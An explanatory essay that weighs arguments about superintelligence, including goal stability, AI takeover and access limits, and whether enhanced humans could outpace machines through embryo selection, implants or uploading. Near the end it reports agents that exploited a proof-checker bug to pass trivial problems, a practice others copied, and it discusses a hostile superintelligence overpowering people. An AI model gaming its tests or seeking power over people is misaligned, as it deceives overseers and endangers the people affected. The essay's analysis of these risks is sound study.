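Defenders of the risk argument answer that a sufficiently advanced Go program would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon reply that such a program is no longer thinking only about Go. They compare it to an army general, who may give up one battle to win a war, whereas a foot soldier just looks for the best way to follow orders. They ask why a machine that could think beyond the game in this way couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. The line between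 the thoughts it can and can't have looks arbitrary to them.

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could have all these thoughts. But he argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the superintelligence would need a standard for judging its goals, and that its current goal would supply that standard. If an AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it had.

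Häggström allows that an AI might sometimes change its goal. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and its paperclips unless it adopted ecosystem protection as its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The paperclip maker would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. This reasoning is all instrumental, so he concludes that both premises can use the instrumental notion.

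Davis argues that an AI could hardly be a master manipulator without understanding what people consider moral, and that once it understands morality, it should be easy to make it behave morally. MIRI answers that an AI can understand a motive without having it, just as a detective can understand why someone committed a murder without wanting to commit one.

Häggström also acknowledges that, contrary to his reply, the paperclip AI might give up its goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and any mind that discovers them must act on them. He is sceptical, and philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, a superintelligence might replace us with something that felt more pleasure, if the objectively right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible.

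Häggström seems to be right that a mind can understand a wide range of subjects and still use all that understanding for one fixed goal. But this shows only that such a mind is possible. People sometimes change what they care about after reflection, which Häggström explains as confusion about what we really want. An AI that learned from human writing might be just as confused, and its goals could then change in ways that neither side of this debate predicts.

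### What the definition doesn't supply

By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people in practically every field, including planning, persuading and inventing. The definition doesn't imply that it would try to overpower anyone, or that it would be in a position to.

Whether such a mind would try to overpower humans depends partly on whether it has goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of the case for risk with the premise that superhuman systems are likely to be "goal-directed". One reason to expect this is that goal-directed systems would be valuable to businesses, and another is that training might produce them even if nobody intended it. These are claims about what companies will build and how training works. A machine could meet every definition of superintelligence without being goal-directed, such as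 an oracle that answered any question brilliantly and then did nothing until the next one.

A goal-directed system would also need goals that conflict with ours. The orthogonality thesis implies that this could happen, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly use it to suggest that hostile AI is likely. Goertzel criticizes Bostrom and Yudkowsky on similar grounds. He thinks their formal arguments show only that the worst cases are possible, while their informal discussion treats them as probable. Häggström replies that a risk only requires a probability above zero. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at roughly 10%, but the orthogonality thesis alone can't support that estimate.

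People who have the power to dominate others don't always use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep it that way, but the government proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected. Bostrom suggests that people often hold back because they are cautious, because extra power is worth less to them the more they have, or because they distrust their allies. He argues that an AI might have none of these reasons, though this depends on how people design it.

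Even a hostile superintelligence would need access and resources. Davis recommends leaving control of power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs, whose behaviour engineers understand very well. Narayanan and Kapoor favour giving each AI only the access its job requires, along with audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They are optimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining too much power but sceptical about making those systems' goals safe. Those who fear superintelligence tend to take the opposite view, because they doubt that any such limits would hold against a much smarter mind. Today's systems are not superintelligent, so neither side can settle this with evidence from them.

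The last added premise is that a superintelligence would have no equal. Bostrom's book describes a hypothetical project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A rival that started six months later and progressed at the same rate would still be three months away from AI that drives most of its own improvement when the leader reached superintelligence. But if the rival were only a week behind, or if progress were much slower, several superintelligences might appear at about the same time. None could then count on overpowering the others, though they might all be stronger than people.

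## How is the path from enhanced human to posthuman to superintelligence argued for?

Some people who expect machines to outthink everyone hope to keep up by becoming superintelligent too. In his 1998 post on weak and strong superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists tend to want to "grow into and become superintelligences themselves". They hope to do so by gradually augmenting their brains, with aids such as drugs, wearable computers and implants, or by uploading their minds.

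### The four stages

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, drew a four-stage path, the enhancement trajectory, from the writings of Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil:

1. An unenhanced human of the twenty-first century
2. A person with major cognitive and physical enhancements
3. A posthuman
4. A superintelligence

Her illustration starts in 2025, when you buy an internet connection for your retina and then neural circuitry that enlarges your working memory. By 2040, nanotechnology is lengthening your life, and you keep adding enhancements. By 2060, many small changes have made you posthuman. You notice connections you would once have missed, and you have little in common with "Naturals", the people who chose to stay as they were. By 2600, you are a superintelligence, and the only real difference between you and a superintelligent AI is that you used to be human.

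Schneider describes this view to test it. She argues that transhumanists can't recommend the path until they can show that the person who starts it would still exist at the end.

The second stage is sometimes called "transhuman". In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner describes the transhuman as an intermediate form with some traits that exceed human capacities. The dates are only illustrative. Schneider notes that some transhumanists expect enormous changes within about 30 years.

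Her illustration covers the first 35 years in some detail and then skips the next 540. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) tells a similar story with a similar gap. At first your bad knee gets better, you concentrate more easily, and you play the saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. Bostrom points out that these changes are all still within the natural human range. In the next scene you have just turned 170, and you and your friends speak a language that can express thoughts no unaugmented person could have.

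The story leaves out how you got from one scene to the other, so it can't count as evidence that the path exists. This isn't a flaw in Bostrom's essay, which sets feasibility aside and asks whether a posthuman life would be good.

### What makes someone posthuman?

Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes becoming posthuman as becoming "something no longer accurately described as human". Bostrom's 2008 essay defines a posthuman more precisely, as a being with at least one "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. The three capacities he lists are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion.

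One capacity is enough to make someone posthuman, so a person could become posthuman through long life alone, which doesn't lead to superintelligence.

Bostrom has also defined a posthuman condition for a whole society, which must meet at least one of these criteria:

- It has more than a trillion people.
- Life expectancy is over 500 years.
- A large share of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum. (On an IQ-style scale, that would be 30 points above the ablest person alive.)
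- Most people have almost complete control over what they see, hear and feel, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering is rare.
- Some other change has occurred that is just as profound.

The trajectory is about individuals, so the individual definition is the relevant one. A trillion people exactly like us would meet the first criterion without including any posthumans, and one posthuman among eight billion ordinary people wouldn't change the condition of society.

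*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) defines posthumans by their independence from humans. It uses the term "Wide Human" for the network of people and the languages, laws, cities and machines they live with. Anything that depends on this network to function and also contributes to it, such as a mobile phone or a toothbrush, is part of it. A posthuman is a descendant of the network that has left it as a result of technical change, or a descendant of such a being. "Descendant" covers AIs and uploads as well as children. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) adds that a robot remains part of the Wide Human as long as its existence depends on its human-related functions.

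Roden avoids the word "enhancement" because a posthuman might gain some abilities and lose others. His example from fiction is the Borg in *Star Trek*, a very capable collective of drones whose individual powers of reflection have been suppressed. He also rejects the idea of a human essence, a set of features that no human could lack, arguing that science explains how species and societies arise without appealing to essences. The philosopher Nicholas Agar had proposed a biological line instead, where enhanced and ordinary people could no longer interbreed. Roden objects that this line would mean little once laboratories routinely moved genes between species.

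Schneider's enhanced person of 2060 could be posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's if she still bought her implants from human companies and lived under human laws. Mining robots that had lost contact with Earth and were copying themselves would be posthuman by Roden's definition even if they were no smarter than ants, though he thinks beings with less than human abilities are unlikely to become that independent.

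Bostrom's definition is more useful here because it measures something the trajectory is supposed to increase. Roden's is more useful for asking whether people could still bargain with posthumans or hold them to an agreement. It also makes no recommendation. *Posthuman Life*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that transhumanists think enhancing humanity would be good, while Roden's "speculative posthumanism" claims only that posthumans could exist.

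### The argument in five premises

Written out as premises, the case for the trajectory looks like this:

1. Technology can raise a person's abilities in small steps.
2. Enough small steps add up to a superintelligence.
3. A mind doesn't depend on the material it runs on.
4. Nothing blocks the climb at the human level.
5. Enhanced minds speed up further enhancement.

The argument could do without the last premise, but the climb might then take longer than anyone could wait.

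Bostrom wrote in 2009 that human brain power is not a fixed constant like the speed of light. Education, sleep, better nutrition for babies and possibly drugs or genetic selection can improve it. But many of these measures mainly help people do what the ablest people can already do, which weakens the argument. If every child ate well, the average would rise, but the maximum might not.

A thousand small steps could turn a human into a posthuman even though no single step would, because "human" has no sharp boundary. Similarly, a man who loses one hair at a time can end up bald. Schneider describes a patient whose doctor replaces 1% of her neurons with artificial ones at each visit, and finds it absurd to pick a percentage at which she becomes someone else. That is a problem for theories of personal identity. The vagueness of "human" is less of a problem for the path to posthumanity, which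 needs only a clear human at the start and a clear posthuman at the end. It would matter more to a legislature that gave posthumans different rights, or to someone who wanted to stop just short of becoming one.

A bigger worry is that small improvements might stop before they reach superintelligence. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are at a "local maximum", where any further gain in intelligence would first require a loss. He replies that AI designers can jump to a distant, promising design as well as taking small steps. This reply is weaker for human enhancement, because an engineer can scrap a failed prototype, but an enhanced person has to be alive and well enough at every stage to want the next one.

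Schneider explains that transhumanists generally think of the mind as a program that the brain runs and that silicon could run too. Bostrom calls this "substrate independence". Kurzweil points out that our neurons replace all their molecules within a month. But the new molecules are the same kind as the old ones, so this doesn't show that a mind could run on silicon.

Chalmers has a better argument. The brain appears to be a machine whose parts follow physical laws, and a close enough simulation of those parts should reproduce what the brain does. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas minds exist in space and time and cause things to happen. A defender could answer that a program running on a particular computer does too. The worry that a perfect simulation might have no experiences is harder to answer. Chalmers sets it aside by judging intelligence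 only by behaviour, but an enhanced person can't do that so easily.

One argument is that intelligence has no barrier at the human level. Bostrom writes that transhumanists see human nature as a "half-baked beginning", and Chalmers also doubts that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. This is convincing about minds in general, but the path starts with a human brain, which may have a lower limit. Chalmers expects living tissue to limit speed and thinks the brain's architecture may limit thought as well. An enhanced person might therefore improve only so far within a brain, and further progress would depend on whether a mind can move to another material.

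Good and Chalmers provide the main support for the claim that enhanced minds would speed up further enhancement, although both were mostly thinking of machines.

### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to before Good's 1965 article. Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959. Good opened the 1965 article with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

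Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why each machine in Good's intelligence explosion could build a better one. A machine that is better than people at design can design something more intelligent than anything people could design. Since people designed the first machine, the one it designs can be more intelligent than itself. The second machine can then design a still more intelligent one, and so on.

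Chalmers turns this into a formal argument with three levels of ability. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what others call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he suggests should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step of the argument with the words "absent defeaters":

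1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within a few more decades.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within centuries, loosely speaking.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or lack of interest.

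Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog report on an earlier talk, criticized Chalmers for refusing to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, although "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" is still hard to measure. Chalmers limits defeaters to things that stop someone from *using* an ability, so the qualification "absent defeaters" can't save the argument from every failure. If nobody could build AI+, the second premise would be false.

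For the first premise, he argues that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise requires an "extendible" method, one that produces more intelligent systems when people improve it. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no smarter. Machine learning, which produced today's leading models, seems to be extendible.

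The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Then

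1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

never gets above about 1.21. There could be infinitely many generations, each smarter than the one before, and the total gain would still be only 21%.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but suspects the gains would grow instead. He compares Turing, who helped design the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This comparison shows that a small difference in ability can have large effects, but not that each advance makes the next one easier. If the easiest improvements come first, smarter designers may need all their extra intelligence just to keep the same pace.

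He also gives a version that doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. It requires some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. He finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. A mind could therefore become vastly better at programming without becoming wise, in which case it wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires both.

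Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the AI+ systems themselves, will decide not to continue. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar have proposed would be an obstacle of this kind.

### Where the argument applies to enhanced people

Chalmers counts anyone whose thinking relies on non-biological parts as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with brain implants would be an AI+. Such a person might discover enhancements that nobody else could, use them, and then discover more. But he suspects enhancement that keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion, because living tissue has limits.

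Good's argument is also hard to apply to enhanced people because it is about a designer building a successor, whereas an enhanced person wants to be the successor. An AI can design a new system from scratch, but a person has to find an improvement that works in the brain they already have. If the best new design does not fit that brain, greater skill at designing minds would benefit a future child or a machine instead.

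Enhancement would also take time. If each round raised intelligence by 10%, a hundredfold increase would take 49 rounds. If each round involved editing the genes of embryos and waiting 25 years for them to grow up, that would take 1,225 years. With a new implant every five years, it would take 245 years. The 575 years in Schneider's illustration would allow one round about every 12 years.

Machines could improve much faster. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which computer speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own time. Once the designers are computers, each doubling also speeds up their work, so the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Designers whose brains stay at biological speed couldn't shorten their working time in this way. The laws of physics would stop the explosion well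 before the speed became infinite.

Schneider's illustration also relies on machines. By 2600, superintelligent AI has been helping to develop your enhancements for years. So even in this optimistic story, people become superintelligent after machines do.

### Vinge's routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the human route a bigger part. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

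- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, perhaps together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human intellect.

He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge distinguished AI, which puts the intelligence in a machine, from Intelligence Amplification (IA), which increases what people can do. He thought IA was very likely the easier path because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people, so building on ourselves should be easier than working out what we are and then building all of that into a machine. His argument was sensible in 1993, but machine learning has since let engineers build very capable systems without first working out how people think.

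Vinge used "amplification" broadly. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested letting human-computer teams compete at chess, to see whether a human could add anything to a strong program. Programs later became so strong that human partners could add little.

This example suggests that amplification can turn into replacement without anyone noticing when it happens. Alpöge and Claude together proved a theorem that no mathematician had proved alone, but Claude did far more than Alpöge could near the end, by Alpöge's own account. A team can outthink everyone without its human member becoming more intelligent. Chalmers would count some tools as part of an "extended mind", and on that view the team might be an enhanced Alpöge. The trajectory seems to need more than this, since few people would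 say you had become superintelligent if your computer did all the difficult thinking.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be clearly safer than AI, but concluded that it wasn't. He thought enhanced individuals could become a "sinister elite", and that a machine built from scratch might be kinder than people, whom millions of years of evolution have made dangerously competitive. Chalmers is more hopeful about minds that start out human, because they would probably keep basic human values, whose faults we at least understand. Those faults could still be dangerous, because a superintelligent person with an ordinary desire for revenge could do more harm than any vengeful person before them.

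### Three claims that often get confused

In the best future Vinge could imagine, "humans themselves would become their own successors". This could mean that people alive today turn into superintelligences, or that they have superintelligent descendants. Both possibilities are easy to confuse with a future in which machines replace us.

The claim that a *person* could become superintelligent is the most demanding, because someone has to remain the same person through every stage, probably including a change in what they are made of.

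The claim that our *descendants* could become superintelligent doesn't require anyone to survive a transformation. Parents might have children slightly more able than themselves, and those children might do the same, though the original parents wouldn't become any smarter. All of them could have biological brains, unless the limit on such brains' intelligence turned out to be well below superintelligence.

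The claim that machines will replace us doesn't require any human enhancement. Good's and Chalmers's arguments support its first part, that machines will become superintelligent. The second part, that those machines will take over from people, is a separate claim about their goals and power.

The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Roden would call an AI our "descendant", Chalmers would call a person with brain implants an "AI+", and Schneider suggests that the superintelligent person of 2600 might best be described as a kind of AI. Chalmers's conclusion that superintelligence is likely would be true even if one machine became superintelligent and every human stayed the same, but a reader could take it to mean that people are likely to become superintelligent.

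Success on one route could still help another. A superintelligent machine might invent enhancements that human scientists would never have found, as in Schneider's illustration, but people would benefit only if the machine was willing to share them or could be made to.

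## Could enhanced humans become superintelligent before machines do?

Enhanced humans will probably not become superintelligent before machines do, unless governments hold AI back for decades. Embryo screening, the only genetic method now on sale, might add a few IQ points to a child who will need 20 years or more to grow up. Brain implants have restored lost abilities but have not made healthy people think better, and brain emulation is still at the stage of worms and flies. AI also faces obstacles, but none of them inherently takes a generation to overcome.

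### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score instead of a random one, the average benefit is

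gain = selection intensity × accuracy × spread among siblings

- Selection intensity is how far the best of a group usually stands above the group's average, in standard deviations. For the best of ten it is 1.54, and for the best of five it is 1.16.
- Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the genetic differences it is supposed to predict. A perfect score has an accuracy of 1.
- Spread is the standard deviation of those genetic differences among siblings.

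The best-known estimate comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which used a spread of 7.5 IQ points, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). With a perfect predictor, choosing one embryo in ten would therefore add about 11.5 points (1.54 × 1 × 7.5). With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain would be about 3.5 points.

The lower figure is close to the result for a real predictor. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated the embryos that pairs of real people might have had. Choosing the best of ten added about 3 IQ points. Choosing the best of five, which is more typical for one round of IVF, added about 2.5. The predictor explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ. If genes account for half of that variation, as a spread of 7.5 implies, its accuracy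 was 0.29.

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would make the gain only about 1.7 times as large, because each further improvement on the best embryo so far is rarer and usually smaller. Better predictors help more than extra embryos, but a predictor has to explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain.

A particular family also could not count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with ten embryos, average parents and a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ was about 106, but 95% of such children would have IQs between 88 and 125. About a quarter would still be below the population average.

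### The predictors now on sale

At least two companies, Nucleus and Herasight, already offer embryo tests for intelligence, according to Live Science (2026). Companies charge up to $50,000 for trait screening, according to *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026). Herasight's laboratory in North Carolina analyses cells from the embryos along with the family's saliva and blood (Michigan Public, 2026).

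According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, selecting embryos with Herasight's predictor is supposed to add six to nine IQ points. Six is believable, but nine is at or above the most that this kind of test could deliver from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts that limit at about six points, even with the best predictor that standard genetic studies could produce. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, puts it at nine. The higher limit assumes that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in IQ scores, while the lower one corresponds to about 14%.

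Real patients would get less than either limit, because the embryo with the best score may be lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allowed for such losses in two groups of IVF patients, the expected gain from the predictors of the time fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Predictors have improved since then, but these losses still reduce the gain.

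Nobody has been able to check the results in adults, because the first baby whose parents used a polygenic score was born in mid-2020 and is now six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the method as experimental and notes most of the data come from modelling.

A couple who choose an embryo in 2027 might have a 25-year-old in 2052 whose IQ is a few points higher than a random sibling's would have been. Even with a perfect predictor, the child of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 112, which millions of people already exceed. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

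### Several generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought a second technology, iterated embryo selection, could produce much larger changes. Scientists would choose the embryos with the best scores, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle would take about six months instead of a human generation. If every cycle added five points, 12 cycles would add 60 points in six years.

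Nobody can do this yet. It requires reliably making healthy human sperm and eggs from stem cells, many times in a row, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that most progress has been in rats and mice. Its guess was that the method was more than ten years away and that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million. The embryos might also have little genetic connection to the parents who raised them, since breeders would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

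It is also unclear what the scores would mean so far outside the normal range. Researchers build them from differences among ordinary people, and variants that each help a little might not keep adding up when someone has thousands of them. A person with all those variants might be the most capable in history, or might be ill. IQ also becomes hard to interpret at that extreme, because it ranks people against each other. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 200 would occur in about one person in 76 billion, so no test could be calibrated for it.

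Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. But each edit has a small effect, and scientists often don't know which variant in a region of DNA is responsible for the effect. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away" (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*). Whichever method worked first, there would be a further delay of years while the child grew up.

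### Brain implants

An implant could avoid that delay by enhancing an adult. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, argues that people will become obsolete unless they merge with AI. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that it is much less clear how this merger is supposed to happen.

A brain-computer interface connects a brain directly to a computer. Electrodes inside the skull give a clearer signal than a headset does, but they require surgery and can cause bleeding, infection or brain damage. In January 2024, Neuralink put its first implant into a person, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. He could soon move a cursor and play chess by thought, though the implant didn't help him find better moves.

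In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant had turned a man's attempts to speak into text with up to 97.5% accuracy. He had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, and few people could understand him without the device. The implant helped him greatly, but people who can already speak would gain nothing from it.

Work on an artificial hippocampus comes closest to enhancing thought. In 2018, researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California recorded patients' brain activity when they remembered something correctly, then stimulated their brains with similar patterns. Scores on memory tasks rose by roughly 35%. The patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A healthy person might gain much less.

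Erler and Müller would count some of these devices as "therapeutic enhancements", because no healthy person can control a computer by thought alone. That is fair, but a new way of controlling a computer does not itself improve the mind. They also describe a headband that BrainCo marketed as a way to train concentration and that some Chinese schools tried on pupils. Critics have questioned whether such devices measure attention reliably, let alone improve it.

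Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, has more ambitious plans. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million and hopes to connect with large numbers of neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. At launch, it had a research programme but no results in people.

Even a very fast connection to a computer might not make its user much more intelligent. It would help with problems where the difficulty lies in typing, reading or looking things up, but any ideas needed would still have to come from the user or from the AI at the other end.

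### Emulating a brain

Uploading would remove the limits of living tissue. Engineers would have to map a brain in enough detail, work out how each part behaves, and run a model of the brain on a computer. The most complete brain maps so far are of small animals.

| Species | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system |
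| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | The whole adult brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | About a cubic millimetre |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | About a cubic millimetre |

A cubic millimetre is less than a millionth of a human brain. A complete map isn't enough either. Scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nearly 40 years later no simulation had reproduced everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or what the chemicals drifting between cells do.

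Results from the fly have been more encouraging. In 2024, researchers built a simple computer model from the wiring of the fly's brain and used it to correctly predict many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But the model reproduces only a few reflexes, whereas an upload would have to preserve a person's memories and habits of thought.

AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons through millions of images, so better AI should speed up brain mapping. This reliance on AI makes uploads less likely to arrive before superintelligent machines. Genewein and colleagues warn that even an AI far beyond human level might not be able to upload human brains. An upload running at ordinary speed would also be no more intelligent than the original person, so someone would still have to make it faster or better. The next section discusses whether it would be the same person.

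### People working with AI

Working with an AI requires neither surgery nor waiting for a new generation, and people already do it. Erler and Müller call it "intellectual augmentation", a term that covers both enhancements and tools that do the thinking for their users. A calculator, for example, helps you get the right answer to a long multiplication without making you better at arithmetic.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI. On average, the teams did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to gain when the human was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better than the human. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

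One reason is that people don't always know when to trust the machine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it often didn't use the better answers available to them.

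Those experiments used models that are now old. AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, so the pattern that Vaccaro and her colleagues found suggests that adding a human would now more often make the results worse than the AI's alone. But an average over short experiments is weak evidence about an expert who directs an AI for weeks. Alpöge chose the approach that led Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that choice probably contributed a great deal.

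If people keep adding something to what AI can do for several more years, a team of humans and AI could become superintelligent before any AI did so alone, though the human members themselves would not be superintelligent. The team's lead would probably be short, because most of its improvement would come from the AI. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to help people too, for instance by processing more data for them, but to help AI disproportionately.

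### Pearce's biological path

David Pearce accepts that the biological route is slow but still thinks it is the one that matters. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he expects gains from choosing and editing children's genes to build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He thinks adults could go faster by editing their own genes. These "biohackers" would use their improved minds to design further edits, much like the loop Good described for machines. They might also grow extra brain tissue and reshape the skull to make room for it.

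Pearce gives an example of why enhancing intelligence genetically would be difficult. Scientists gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene, and the mice learned better but also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might add a variant of the SCN9A gene to reduce the pain. That edit could have side effects too, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with each added edit. Among 100 candidate edits there are 4,950 possible pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

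Pearce acknowledges that careful trials in humans would take decades because humans live so long, and he doubts that ethics committees would approve most of them. He expects people to experiment on themselves anyway. This might save time, but if a few volunteers with different genes each tried a different mixture of edits, it would be hard to learn which edits had worked.

Pearce's best answer is that "narrow" AI could simulate the edits first, so that people and machines improve together. He calls this symbiosis, and thinks it makes talk of machines replacing us premature. But software able to predict how hundreds of edits would change a living mind would itself have to be extraordinarily capable. Its developers could use that capability to improve AI immediately, while biohackers would have to wait for their neurons to grow.

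Pearce also sets a different standard for superintelligence. He regards digital computers as "zombies", with no experiences, and argues that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence must be conscious and able to empathise with other minds. If he is right, digital computers could never qualify, and enhanced humans would become superintelligent first, however long they took. Consciousness and empathy are reasonable things to want in our successors. But Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, and an AI that felt nothing could still outthink everyone centuries before Pearce's posthumans arrived.

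### The machines' four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might get from AGI to ASI:

- **Scale:** Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. They might also run millions of fast copies of an AGI, even if no single copy was smarter than a person.
- **New methods:** Researchers find a better design or way of training. This route is the hardest to forecast.
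- **Collectives:** Many AGIs specialise and work together, perhaps as a fully automated company, and achieve what none could alone.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up AI research, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

These routes can reinforce each other. For example, a new method might make training cheaper, and the savings could pay for more copies to do research.

The first is the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would mean a ten-billion-fold increase, while a child born from an embryo selected at the start would be only nine years old. No input to any form of human enhancement grows nearly this fast, although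 intelligence doesn't increase in proportion to computing.

In their account of recursive improvement, people became more capable in recent history mainly by building up knowledge and dividing their work, because human genes change so slowly. AI can do both, and developers can also rewrite its code, the equivalent of its genes, in an afternoon.

Progress in AI could slow for several reasons. Developers might run out of good training data, money, chips or energy. Neural networks might be the wrong approach. Research might also keep getting harder, as it has in chipmaking, where sustaining the historical rate of progress takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But if AI could do the research, a tenfold annual increase in effective compute would supply 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost in about 15 months, although they would still have to wait for experiments.

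The "abstraction barrier" is the friction that would help humans most. On this hypothesis, AI trained on human writing can recombine our concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. A model that had read only texts from before Newton would probably not have arrived at general relativity. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this hypothesis, but they don't refute it, because Claude had centuries of human mathematics to draw on. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AIs might get far beyond human level even if the barrier is real.

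Another is the "evaluation problem". Developers need a way to tell whether a superhuman system is really improving. In one study, AI agents at a simulated conference were asked to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. A system that learns to fool its tests may stop getting better at the real task, so the evaluation problem could stall progress as well as make it dangerous.

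Any of these could delay ASI by years, and several together might delay it by longer. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know. But ten years would be too short for even one generation of selected embryos to grow up, let alone for the repeated rounds of enhancement that superintelligence would require. The evidence therefore suggests that machines would become superintelligent first, probably by decades. An unexpected way to enhance adult brains could change this, but nothing researchers have shown in people so far points to one.

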